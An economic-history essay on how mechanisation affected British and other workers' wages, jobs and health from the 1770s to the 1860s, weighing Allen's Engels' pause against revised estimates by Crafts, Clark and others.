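High pay for weavers later made a slow power loom worth buying, but it did not give Edmund Cartwright the idea. He began designing power looms in 1784, more than a decade before weavers' best years, and spent about £30,000 on them without making a profitable one. Allen's further suggestion that the power loom might never have been invented without the weavers' boom therefore seems too strong.

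If Allen is broadly right, mechanisation first raised the weavers' pay and later reduced it, so the size of their loss depends on the starting date. The loss looks largest when measured from 1806, because spinning machines had already raised their pay by then. A fairer comparison starts around 1770, when a weaver and a building labourer earned about the same. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the labourer, whose trade had not been mechanised, earned three or four times as much as the hand weaver.

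### Croppers, knitters and threshers

Among the other Luddite trades, hand cropping died out within a generation or so because the shearing frame did everything a cropper did. Powered machines did not replace the knitters' hand frames on any scale until after 1850, yet knitters were so poor in the 1840s that the government appointed a commissioner to find out why. Their case shows that people working at home for piece rates in a crowded trade could fall into poverty without a new machine, which is a reason not to blame the power loom for everything that happened to the weavers.

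The next major wave of machine-breaking came in the countryside. Threshing, or beating grain out of the husk, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and took their name from "Captain Swing", a fictitious leader like Ned Ludd. There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The courts passed 252 death sentences.

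Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate threshing machines. They found unrest in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without. They report winter unemployment in 1834 as 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, but their averages for all parishes, 12.8 per cent in winter and 6.7 per cent in summer, suggest that these figures are the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Summer unemployment did not differ, as one would expect if the machines were responsible, since labourers threshed in winter.

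Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared a riot, or machines and riots may have had a common cause. To address this, Caprettini and Voth used the share of heavy clay soil in each parish, which affected how much wheat farmers grew. Wheat was the only crop that early machines threshed profitably. Parishes with more heavy soil had fewer machines and also fewer riots, which is good evidence that the machines caused unrest. How much they caused is less certain, because the machines were counted from advertisements, which reveal only some of them. The effect was stronger where enclosure had taken away common land, and there was less unrest near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work.

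### Workers overseas

British cotton mills also affected Indian workers, who had no say in British politics. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours, and Indian spinners were reputed to be the most productive in the world. By about 1795 British machines needed only 300 hours, which no hand spinner could match. Many Indian spinners lost their living to imported yarn, and weavers lost markets at home and abroad to British cloth. The number who lost their livelihoods has long been disputed, partly because other Indian weavers survived by using the cheap yarn, as British weavers had. India still had enough hand looms in 1942 for an official committee to report on them.

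Any count of the people harmed by the cotton machines is badly incomplete without the enslaved people in the United States who grew much of the mills' raw cotton. The American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. The spinning machines and the cotton gin, which separates the fibre from the seeds, made enslaved people's labour far more valuable rather than displacing them. The gain went to the planters and their customers, because the workers were unpaid and could not leave. In a free market, it should have raised their wages. Slaveholders moved enslaved people by force across the Deep South, and Acemoglu and Johnson note that many economic histories of cotton leave out both this and the growing intensity of slavery.

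### Bootmakers and telephone operators

Some workers fared much better when their trades were mechanised. In 1851 about 220,000 people in England made boots and shoes, roughly one worker in thirty. Organised workers kept the sewing machine out of the trade in 1855, but manufacturers were using it by 1858. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, people using the new methods could make more than four times as much as before. Later machines took over other steps.

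The economic historian Hillary Vipond has traced the mechanisation of bootmaking through the British censuses of 1851 to 1911. Census clerks had sorted people into about 800 industries, with all bootmakers in one group. Vipond went back to the words householders had written on their forms, as she explains in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* (2022). This let her distinguish binders, who sewed the upper part of a boot by hand, from sewing machinists, who did the same job with a machine. Her main results appear in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). The industry lost 152,000 craft jobs and gained 144,000 new ones. Few existing bootmakers lost their jobs, and the old crafts shrank mainly because young men stopped entering them.

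This is the most encouraging British case, but it has drawbacks. England's population roughly doubled between 1851 and 1911, so a trade that kept the same number of jobs had only about half as many for each person looking for work. The work also moved. Craft bootmakers had lived all over England, but nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. Women may have done worse than men. Nearly every county lost 90 per cent of its binders, and Vipond (2020), in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, made a preliminary estimate that about 30,000 female bootmakers had lost their work to machines. Her later finding about young men may not apply to these women.

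American telephone operators had almost the opposite experience. In the 1920s, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women, who connected each call by plugging in wires. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American telephone network, which let callers dial for themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) compared cities before and after the change and found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. These jobs were only about 2 per cent of young women's employment, but turnover was so high that the change may have removed a possible first job for as many as 10 to 15 per cent of an age group.

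Even so, young women's employment did not fall in these cities. Those who would once have become operators worked instead as typists, secretaries or restaurant staff, for similar or slightly lower pay. But in manufacturing cities, and in places where demand was weak during the Depression, the lost jobs seem to have outweighed the new ones.

The women who already worked at the switchboards suffered more. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow them from one census to the next, because most women changed their names when they married. They compared each operator with a working woman of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not yet switched to dialling. Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Many women of the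 time left work as they grew older anyway, which limits the total loss. But the loss was greatest for those who had meant to stay, because telephone work was one of the few jobs in which a woman could make a career.

### Why some trades suffered less

| Trade | How fast the old work went | Jobs the trade still offered | Other work nearby | How long the harm lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners | Over about 60 years, cotton first | Very few, and over half for men and boys | Little for women in many villages | 1780s to at least the mid-1830s |
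| Hand-loom weavers | Pay fell 59 per cent in 14 years | Few in factories before the 1820s | Little in Lancashire | From about 1806 until the trade died out |
| Bootmakers | Over about 50 years | Almost as many as before, in fewer places | Varied by county | Slight for most men already in the trade |
| Telephone operators | At once within each city | Far fewer | Offices and restaurants, outside the worst of the Depression | Still visible after ten years for those in the job |

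Speed matters because people leave any trade as they age. If a working life lasts forty years and a trade has equal numbers of every age, it can lose a quarter of its workers in ten years and half in twenty by hiring no one, without dismissing anybody. Bootmaking lost about two-thirds of its craft jobs in sixty years, which is well within that limit. Vipond told Platypus Economics that she thought the slow pace mattered a great deal. Hand weaving, by contrast, kept taking people on while its pay was falling.

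AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that the change was slow because nearly everything else the company did depended on how it connected calls, and because the new switches were at first profitable only in large markets. But in most cities the company converted all its subscribers on the same day, so the slow national pace gave an operator little protection once the change reached her own exchange.

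A slow change also does not help people who have not yet started work. Hand spinning took about sixty years to disappear, long enough for all the women spinning in 1770 to grow old. Their daughters and granddaughters still needed the income, and in many villages nothing replaced it. By contrast, young men who did not become craft bootmakers could take factory jobs, and young women in American cities could work as typists.

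Sales of cotton yarn grew enormously, but not enough to save the spinners' jobs, because output per worker had risen a hundredfold. Bootmakers' output per worker rose far less, and cheaper boots and a growing population increased sales almost enough to offset it. Weavers gained from the demand for cloth until machines could weave it more cheaply.

Having other work nearby probably mattered most. It is the clearest difference between the village spinners and the young women of the 1920s, and threshers who lived near a manufacturing town also rioted less. Such work helps most when the displaced worker can get it, and a mill might hire a fifty-year-old weaver's daughter but not the weaver himself.

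These few trades are not a fair sample of all mechanised trades. Schneider says hand spinning was unusual both in how many people it employed and in how far the machines outperformed them. Historians are also more likely to study a trade that collapsed, or whose workers rioted, than one that changed quietly. The cases therefore show what can happen to displaced workers, and some of the reasons, but not how often it happens.

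### Factory discipline and the loss of independence

In *The Making of the English Working Class*, the historian E. P. Thompson argued that weavers lost more than wages. He described a household in which young children wound bobbins, older ones checked the cloth or helped with the shuttle, and the wife wove between her other tasks. The family chose its own mealtimes, and "work did not prevent conversation or singing". In his account, a weaver who entered a mill lost standing because he stopped being "a self-motivated man, however poor" and became somebody's servant. Weavers resisted the mills until poverty forced them to give in.

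Acemoglu and Johnson, who take up his case, add that factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had left another owner's mill. A worker who disliked the hours or the foreman could not easily go elsewhere, and so had less chance of bargaining over pay. They also warn against idealising life before the factories. In Thompson's household the children worked too, and by the 1830s a weaver at home still had to work fourteen hours or more, though he had some freedom, mainly in choosing when to work them.

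Harsher conditions helped make the early power loom profitable. It was slower than a good hand weaver, so factory owners needed long days and lower-paid workers to compete. Some economists, following Stephen Marglin, think factories in general gained much of their advantage from letting owners set the pace and length of the working day. If so, part of the saving on each piece of cloth came from the machine and part from longer hours and lower pay, and the two can't be separated by measuring productivity per worker.

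In 1820 a hand weaver earned 25 pence a week less than a factory worker, a gap equal to a fifth of factory pay. This gap would measure how much weavers valued their independence only if they could have taken factory jobs, and most could not. Thompson's evidence that people hated the mills is convincing, but the number of weavers who stayed at their looms by choice is unknown.

Child labour existed before factories, which moved it out of the home and put it under an overseer. The number of children factories employed is uncertain. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) matched children named in cotton factories' age certificates and school attendance records with the 1851 census, and found that the census missed some of them. The census probably missed children who helped at a family loom even more often, so it is hard to say whether mechanisation increased the total number of working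 children. The fast-growing coal industry also relied on the low-paid work of women and children.

Work was reorganised in much the same way in American shoemaking, where pay and jobs followed a different course from weaving. Mulligan (1981), in *Mechanization and Work in the American Shoe Industry*, studied Lynn, Massachusetts, where a craftsman had once made a whole shoe in a small workshop, among his family. Between 1852 and 1883 the work moved into factories, where each person did one step. In English bootmaking, riveters and machine operators also replaced all-round craftsmen, so a man could keep a job in the trade but lose the use of most of his skill.

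Mechanisation did not make every job worse. Factory workers often gave up control over their work for higher and steadier wages. Schneider and Vipond cite James Bessen, who found that American weavers needed more skill as machines took over some of their tasks. They also cite Chin and colleagues, who found that crews on steamships earned 40 per cent more on average than crews on sailing ships. Steamships needed well-paid engineers and unskilled hands, but had much less work for experienced sailors and none for sailmakers.

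## Did British wages stagnate, and were machines the cause?

Friedrich Engels, later Marx's co-author, wrote in 1845 that England's industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". He meant that workers in general, not just the ruined hand-loom weavers, had gained almost nothing from decades of rising output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that he was largely right. On the figures Allen cited, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Allen named this period Engels' pause.

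Other historians dispute both figures. They also disagree about whether machines caused the gap between them.

### What goes into a real wage

To estimate real wages in the past, historians need to know what people were paid, what their usual purchases cost, and how many days they worked. Suppose a labourer earned 18 pence a day in 1780 and 24 pence in 1840, and worked 250 days in each year. His annual earnings rose from 4,500 pence to 6,000. If a basket of a year's food, fuel, clothing and housing cost 4,500 pence in 1780 and 5,000 in 1840, he could buy one basket in 1780 and 1.2 in 1840, so his real wage rose by 20 per cent. A historian who priced the 1840 basket at 5,400 pence would find a rise of only 11 per cent. Another who priced it at 5,000 but thought he worked 300 days in 1840 would find a rise of 44 per cent.

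The measured wage trend also depends on which workers are counted. One long series of day wages shows no upward trend between 1570 and 1850, but Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race between Population and Technology*, point out that it follows building workers in London, who did not share in the growing prosperity of the north.

The number of days worked is the hardest thing to find out. Account books often record a day's pay but seldom how many days a man worked in the year, so historians have usually assumed 250, or a five-day week with two weeks off. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to men hired by the year. Many of these men also received board and lodging, which they valued at the price of a standard basket that included 2,500 calories of food a day, linen, candles, lamp oil, fuel and rent.

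They then reasoned that a day labourer would work about as many days as he needed to match the income of a man hired by the year. Dividing yearly pay by the day wage gives that number, which rises from fewer than 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution. The calculation assumes that men could switch freely between the two kinds of contract and that day labourers could find work whenever they wanted. Neither was likely in a slump or in a village with too many labourers.

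If the working year lengthened, yearly earnings could rise without any increase in daily pay. A man who works 300 days instead of 250 at an unchanged daily wage earns 20 per cent more and has fifty fewer days to himself. Yearly output per worker also rises, even if nobody produces more in a day. Allen did not adjust for this, and he accepts that longer or harder work may explain part of the productivity growth he reports.

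### Four estimates of the rise

*Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares four estimates of real wage growth from 1780 to 1840. The lowest comes from Charles Feinstein, whose index of manual workers' earnings most historians still use. Allen kept Feinstein's money wages but revised his price index. The highest comes from Gregory Clark, who built a new price index.

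| Estimate | Total rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 0.2% |
| Allen | 18% | 0.3% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 0.5% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 0.6% |

Clark's figure is almost four times Feinstein's, mainly because they measured prices differently. Allen thinks some of Clark's price series are better than Feinstein's and others worse. When he combined the best of both, the result was much closer to Feinstein's. That is a good reason to prefer the lower figures, but the evidence on prices is patchy, and a later revision could change them again.

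"Stagnation" is a fair description of Feinstein's figure. Clark's growth rate is too high for that word, though even at his rate real wages would take about 110 years to double.

These estimates contain little information about women, many of whom had lost their income from spinning. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, find that women who could not work long hours fell behind both men and women who worked full-time. A family could easily have been poorer if the husband's pay rose by a tenth but the wife lost her spinning work.

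The figure for growth in output per worker has also changed. Crafts recalculated Allen's 46 per cent from the same sources and got 39. Newer national accounts, published by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues in 2015, give 38.4. Output per worker still rose faster than wages on three of the four estimates.

Clark believes workers did better than the economy as a whole. Alongside his wage series, he estimates that output per person grew only 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73 per cent in an earlier estimate by Crafts. His estimate depends on his view that national income was already large in 1801 and that landlords had hidden much of their rent from the new income tax. He inferred the hidden rent from the leases of charity land. Allen replies that these were new leases, and that during wartime inflation new rents were much higher than those most tenants were paying. Several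 estimates of national income made at the time were also close to the lower, traditional figure. Allen's argument seems stronger.

### Why wages might wait for capital

Allen argues that wages could not rise until the country had built up enough capital to use its inventions. Suppose that ten weavers work ten looms, and an improvement lets each weaver mind two. Until somebody pays for more looms, the workshop can make no more cloth than before, and it needs only five weavers to make it. Weavers are now plentiful and looms are scarce, so the owners of the looms can keep most of the gain. Once there are twenty looms, the workshop needs all ten weavers again, and they can bargain for a share of the doubled output.

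Allen built a model of the whole economy along these lines. In it, inventions act like a sudden increase in the number of workers, all of whom need equipment. The outcome depends on how easily employers can use labour in place of capital, and he estimated that in 1810 they could hardly do so. His elasticity of substitution was about 0.2, which means that if labour became 10 per cent cheaper relative to capital, employers would use only about 2 per cent more labour for each unit of capital. Substitution was hard partly because much investment went into the houses and streets that every new worker needed in the growing towns, and partly because most trades had only one practical way of doing the work.

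Scarce capital earned high profits. Allen finds that the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Over the same period, profits' share of national income rose from about 20 per cent to more than 40, and labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to around half.

The high profits eventually ended the pause. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while owners of capital saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landlords about 14 per cent of their rents. As profits grew, investment rose from 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital for the new methods, and wages began to rise along with output. In Allen's account, the recovery that Ricardo expected "soon" took about forty years.

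Allen set up his model to match the growth of output throughout the period and the division of income in 1770 and 1860. The model then produced a pause in wage growth at about the right time, although he had not built one in. This counts in its favour, but he also reports that the model worked almost as well when he refitted it to Clark's higher wage estimates. Because it can fit either wage history, the model offers a possible explanation of a pause but cannot show how deep the pause was.

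### How large was the gap?

Economists including Carl Frey and, separately, Acemoglu and Restrepo have cited Engels' pause as a warning about artificial intelligence. Crafts thinks it is a poor precedent. He kept Allen's series for real wages, although other series are more favourable to workers, and compared it with the newer national accounts. The last column of the table below gives the real product wage, pay adjusted for the prices of what the economy produces rather than what workers buy.

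| 1770 = 100 | Output per worker | Real wage | Real product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

In the fifty years to 1820, real wages rose by 11.6 per cent and output per worker by 15.9 per cent. If wages had kept up with output, the average worker in 1820 would have been 4 per cent better off. By 1840 this gap had widened to 13 per cent. Allen's original figures for the pause, a 46 per cent rise in output per worker and a 12 per cent rise in real wages, imply a gap of 30 per cent.

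By Crafts's figures, workers did fall behind, mostly after 1820. But they gained so little in the first half-century mainly because output per worker hardly grew. Even if they had received all of the increase, their pay would have risen by less than a third of 1 per cent a year.

### Why the choice of prices decides the labour share

Allen and Crafts disagree most sharply about the labour share. Both put it at 55.8 per cent in 1800. By 1860 it had fallen to 44.4 per cent according to Allen, but risen to 60.2 per cent according to Crafts.

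Let *w* be the average money wage, *L* the number of workers, *Y* the quantity of goods and services the economy produces, and *p* their average price. Workers receive *wL* out of a national income of *pY*, so

labour share = *wL* ÷ *pY* = (*w* ÷ *p*) ÷ (*Y* ÷ *L*).

The labour share is therefore the real product wage divided by output per worker. The price *p* has to cover everything the economy produces, including machinery and exported cloth. Allen had no such annual price index for the period, so he used the real wage, which depends on the prices of bread, rent and other things workers bought.

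The choice of prices determines whether the labour share appears to rise or fall between 1800 and 1840. Output per worker rose by a factor of 143.9 ÷ 113.8, or 1.265, and the real product wage rose by a factor of 139.8 ÷ 104.2, or 1.342. The labour share therefore rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.265 = 59.2 per cent in 1840. Using the ordinary real wage, which rose by a factor of only 1.163, gives 51.3 per cent for 1840. Both calculations use the same money wages and output, and differ only in the prices.

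Prices explain less of the disagreement by 1860. Crafts prints a labour share of 60.2 per cent for that year, but his index numbers give 62.0, so two digits may have been swapped. With consumer prices the formula gives 54.8 per cent, still ten points above Allen's figure. Much of the remaining difference comes from the older output estimates, in which output per worker rose by nearly 70 per cent between 1800 and 1860, compared with 44 per cent in the newer ones.

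The two sets of prices moved apart because Britain was making cloth increasingly cheaply and selling much of it abroad. Suppose a mill pays a spinner 10 shillings a week when a yard of cloth and a loaf of bread each sell for a shilling. If cloth falls to sixpence and bread stays the same, the mill has to sell twenty yards instead of ten to cover his wage, which still buys ten loaves. Part of the gain has gone to whoever buys the cloth. In 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought 44 per cent fewer imports than in 1801, so many of the people who gained from the spinning machines were foreign customers.

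Allen had tried to rule out the effect of prices by dividing the wage bill by the national income, both in the money of the time, which does not require a price index. Using older income figures, he found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The dispute is therefore also about the size of the national income in those years, and here most of the evidence favours Crafts. Clark has labour's share rising from 57.7 per cent in 1800 to 64.5 per cent in 1840. Humphries and Weisdorf have it falling below 60 per cent in early industrialisation and then recovering to 65 per cent. Allen's own later estimates, based on contemporary tables of the incomes of different classes, put it at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

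Even on Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2 per cent of income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860. Almost all of the increase came at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 21.8 per cent to 8.5 per cent. Crafts calls this a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche", from old money to new.

Workers' living standards can lag behind output even when the labour share is steady. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, an article from ITIF, a think tank that opposes slowing AI down, cites the steady share as evidence against Engels' pause. It also denies that the average British worker waited fifty years for wages to rise. Crafts's figures support the first point, but they show real wages rising by less than 12 per cent in the fifty years after 1770. The article also wrongly credits Engels with the phrase "Engels'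 pause", which is Allen's.

All four wage estimates show slow growth by later standards. Allen and Crafts agree that real wages lagged behind output per worker until about 1840, that capital gained at the expense of land, and that the lag did not last. Neither doubts that mechanisation ruined the hand-loom weavers. Clark thinks wages rose faster than output, but even his series of day wages has no upward trend before 1800.

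### War, harvests and the reach of the machines

Food was expensive for reasons unrelated to machinery. Bad harvests and the wars with France raised its price at the start of the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it high until 1846. In the series that Crafts and Mills use, real earnings in 1800, when grain prices shot up, were 18 per cent lower than in 1780, but by 1820 they were 7 per cent higher than in 1780. Whether a historian finds a steep fall or a healthy rise therefore depends on whether they measure from 1780 to 1800 or from 1800 onwards, though the machines were much the same in both periods.

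Allen mentions these events but leaves them out of his model. Since the model reproduces the pause without them, he suggests they may have been incidental. That does not follow, because if expensive bread explains part of the gap between wages and output, a model that explains the whole gap without bread must be giving too much weight to something else.

The other difficulty with blaming machines is that there were few of them. Crafts notes that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of workers even in 1851. Farming and most services had changed little. Steam engines supplied about 165,000 horsepower in 1830, and they added only 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Their largest contribution, 0.41 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, when wages were already rising and about a century after James Watt's patent.

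However, counting the jobs in mechanised industries understates how many workers the machines affected. A machine that does the work of a hundred people displaces far more workers than it employs. The women who lost their spinning work, and later the hand weavers, could push down pay in any trade they were able to enter, which could have held wages down well beyond the textile districts. We cannot tell from the national figures whether this happened, because they also reflect everything else that affected wages in those years.

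New kinds of work also appeared. The lower middle class, which included many shopkeepers and clerks, grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Crafts sees this as a sign that new tasks were offsetting the displacement effect. The share of families who were workers stayed at about 61 per cent.

### What would population growth have done to wages?

Britain's population was growing faster than ever before. It grew by about 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770, and by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. In an economy with a fixed amount of land and little new technology, more people meant more competition for work and food, so wages fell.

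Crafts estimated what this surge in population would have done to wages in the pre-industrial economy, which could support growth of just under 0.5 per cent a year without a fall in real wages. By 1820 the population was about 35 per cent larger than it would have been at that limit. An earlier study had estimated that each extra 1 per cent of population lowered wages by about 0.7 per cent, which implies a fall of roughly 25 per cent, or 19 per cent if the effect is compounded. Wages in fact rose by 11.6 per cent. That left the average worker in 1820 barely better off than his grandfather but, on this reckoning, some 40 to 50 per cent better off than he would have been without the industrial revolution.

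Crafts and Mills took the idea further with a statistical model of wages, births and deaths from 1570 to 1850. They estimate that the rate at which the population could grow without wages falling rose from 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 to 1.5 per cent afterwards. Meanwhile, people were marrying earlier and having more children, and fewer were dying of epidemic diseases such as smallpox. In the model, real earnings in 1840 would have been 93 per cent higher without these changes. Keeping only the underlying birth rate at its 1760 level raises earnings by 61 per cent, and keeping only the underlying death rate at its 1760 level raises them by 21 per cent.

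Allen's model has a quite different design but gives a similar result. When Allen removed population growth from it, wages rose almost in step with output per worker and the pause disappeared. Owners no longer had to equip and house so many new workers, so capital did not become scarce. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising well, so he concludes that the pause needed both rapid population growth and new technology, at a time when capital had not yet caught up.

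The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is very uncertain. Crafts and Mills estimate that before 1760 each extra 1 per cent of population lowered wages by about 3.2 per cent, more than four times the figure Crafts used in his other calculation. At that rate, the same 35 per cent of extra people would have cut wages by about 60 per cent. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth had earlier guessed that income per head would have fallen by only 8 to 18 per cent. For the years after 1760, Crafts and Mills put the effect at 1.1, with a standard error of 2.3, so their data are consistent with population having no effect on wages. The figure of 93 per cent depends on that estimate, and they call their simulations reference scenarios rather than confident predictions.

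Their argument also assumes that industry did not cause the population to grow. If young people married earlier because mills and workshops offered them a living, industrialisation caused much of the population growth whose effect on wages it then offset, and wages might have been about the same without it. Crafts and Mills think this is unlikely to be the main explanation. The age at marriage fell in farming districts as well as industrial ones, and there is evidence that poor relief, which paid allowances for children, encouraged larger families. They admit that the question is still open. The model also doesn't isolate the effect of machinery, since it counts anything that raised the demand for labour as technological progress.

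### Two Englands

Comparing counties gives better evidence about machines than the national average does, because the mills were concentrated in a few counties. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) uses farm labourers' wages, which were probably close to what other unskilled men earned nearby. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose by 80 to 90 per cent in industrialising counties and by only 15 to 25 per cent in agricultural ones. Prices rose by about 50 per cent, so real wages rose by 20 to 27 per cent in the industrialising counties and fell by 17 to 23 per cent in the agricultural ones.

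They checked whether the north had become a more expensive place to live. Regional differences in the cost of living were small in the 1840s, and in the 1790s food cost about the same in both regions, or slightly more in the north. Crafts and Mills find a similar contrast between individual counties. From 1770 to 1840, real wages rose by 23 per cent in Lancashire, where the population more than quadrupled, and fell by 25 per cent in Dorset, where it rose by 80 per cent. If population growth alone had determined wages, they should have fallen further in Lancashire than in Dorset.

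Kelly and colleagues call the stagnation of national wages "a statistical artefact" of combining two regions where wages moved in opposite directions. That is slightly too strong, since the average is real and the southern labourers in it did become poorer. But very few workers had the flat wages shown in the national series. Because the regions diverged, any national estimate also depends on where its records come from. Only 14 per cent of the payments that Humphries and Weisdorf collected, spanning nearly six centuries, came from the north.

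Wages thus rose where the machines were, which is evidence against the claim that machines made workers in general poorer. But the north had started with lower wages, so some of its gain may have been catching up as canals and better roads joined the regions into one market. Machines may also have lowered wages in places that had none, since a labourer in Wiltshire could lose work to a mill in Yorkshire. The south and west had been the centre of English woollen cloth-making for centuries, and their industry declined as the north mechanised. Kelly and colleagues think the old cloth districts did not mechanise too because they lacked the metalworkers and toolmakers who could build and repair the new machinery.

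County averages also hide losses. Lancashire had some of the fastest wage growth in England, as measured by farm labourers' pay, but hand-loom weavers' pay there collapsed.

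## Did people live longer and healthier lives?

A labourer who moved from Dorset to Lancashire in the 1830s could expect higher pay, but more of his children were likely to die if he settled in one of the big towns. Real wages do not measure those deaths, so historians of living standards also study death rates and, less reliably, people's heights.

The usual measure of health is life expectancy at birth, the average age to which newborns would live if that year's death rates held throughout their lives. In England it varied between 35 and 40 years from 1600 to 1800, according to *Three score and ten?* (Davenport and Oeppen, 2024). Peter Laslett estimated it at 37.6 years in 1811, in figures reprinted in Thornber's *The Population of England from 1691 to 1871*. Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2015), gives 40.2 years for men and 42.2 for women in England and Wales in 1841, the year of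 the first official life table. Life expectancy had hardly changed by 1871 but has roughly doubled since.

| | England, or England and Wales | World |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1800s | 37.6 (1811) | about 30 |
| Early 1900s | 51 for men, 55 for women (1910–12) | 32 (1900) |
| Latest | 80 for men, 83.8 for women (2025) | 73 (2023) |

The early world figure is a rough estimate from *Life Expectancy* (Roser, Ortiz-Ospina and Ritchie, 2013), which puts every region at around 30 years before the modern rise. The later figures come from Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, which also shows that life expectancy more than doubled in every region, including those that industrialised late or very little.

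The rise in life expectancy has recently slowed in Britain. England's provisional figures for 2025 are a record, but ONS's *National life tables* (2025) show almost no change across the United Kingdom in ten years. *What is happening to life expectancy in England?* (2018, updated July 2026), by the health think tank the King's Fund, adds that men can now expect 60.9 years in good health and women 61.3. Both figures have fallen by more than two years since 2017–19, though they depend on how people rate their own health.

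### How child deaths pull down the average

Many people lived well past the life expectancy of about 41, which was low partly because so many children died. At 1841 death rates, 138 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, and more than a quarter died before their fifth. Children who reached five had an even chance of reaching sixty, and nearly 100 of the original 1,000 reached eighty. The most common age of death for adults was around seventy.

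Two groups are enough to rebuild the average. Suppose that a quarter of children die before they are five, at one and a half on average. The rest live to 55, the age a five-year-old could expect to reach in 1841 according to Our World in Data's *It's not just about child mortality, life expectancy increased at all ages* (2020). Life expectancy at birth is then

0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 55 = 41.6 years.

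A five-year-old can now expect to reach 82. Fewer deaths before five explain between a third and a half of the rise in life expectancy, depending on whether one counts them before or after the longer lives of survivors. If no child had died before five and nothing else had changed, life expectancy would have risen from 41.6 to 55, a gain of 13 years, and longer lives after five would account for the other 27. If survivors' lives had lengthened first, it would have risen to 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 82 = 61.9, and preventing deaths before five would then have added 20.

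Life expectancy also rose for older people, but later. In 1841, a man of 65 could expect to live another 10.9 years and a woman another 11.5. The figures for the United Kingdom are now 18.7 and 21.2. The ONS compared a century of life tables and found that lower mortality among babies and children accounted for much of the improvement in the first half of the twentieth century, while most of the gain at older ages came in the fifty years before 2012.

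### Industrial towns in the 1830s and 1840s

National life expectancy rose between about 1760 and 1820, then barely changed until the 1870s. Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, argued that the flat national average hid disastrous mortality in the industrial towns. They estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. For about 1841 they put it at 25.3 years in Manchester and 25.7 in Liverpool, when the national figure was about 41. Infant deaths explain only part of the gap. A 50-year-old in Liverpool could expect to live 16 more years, compared with 21 in England generally, according to a table from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations*.

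Szreter blamed politics for towns becoming deadlier in the decades after 1820. Towns had grown quickly before then without getting deadlier, he argued, but the new ones lacked an established administration, and their ratepayers would not pay for decent water, drains and housing.

The historian Romola Davenport went back to the sources. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that the estimate for the 1830s rests on burial lists from a single city, Glasgow, and the one for the 1840s on official life tables for Liverpool and Manchester. Liverpool's table used the deaths of one year. Manchester's covered only the parts of the district that officials regarded as urban, with 163,561 people, while the figures for later decades cover the whole district, including villages outside the town. Comparing the two makes the 1840s look worse than the 1850s even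 if nothing changed. Davenport recalculated life expectancy from seven years of deaths, keeping to the same kind of district throughout:

| Life expectancy at birth | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 36 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 34 | 33 | 39 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 39 |

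On these figures, the towns were as unhealthy for the next quarter of a century as they were in the 1840s, so that decade was not a special crisis. Szreter and Mooney's lower figure may still be the better guide for a family living in the middle of Manchester, since the yearly death rate was 35 per 1,000 in the urban parts of the district and 21 in the rural parts.

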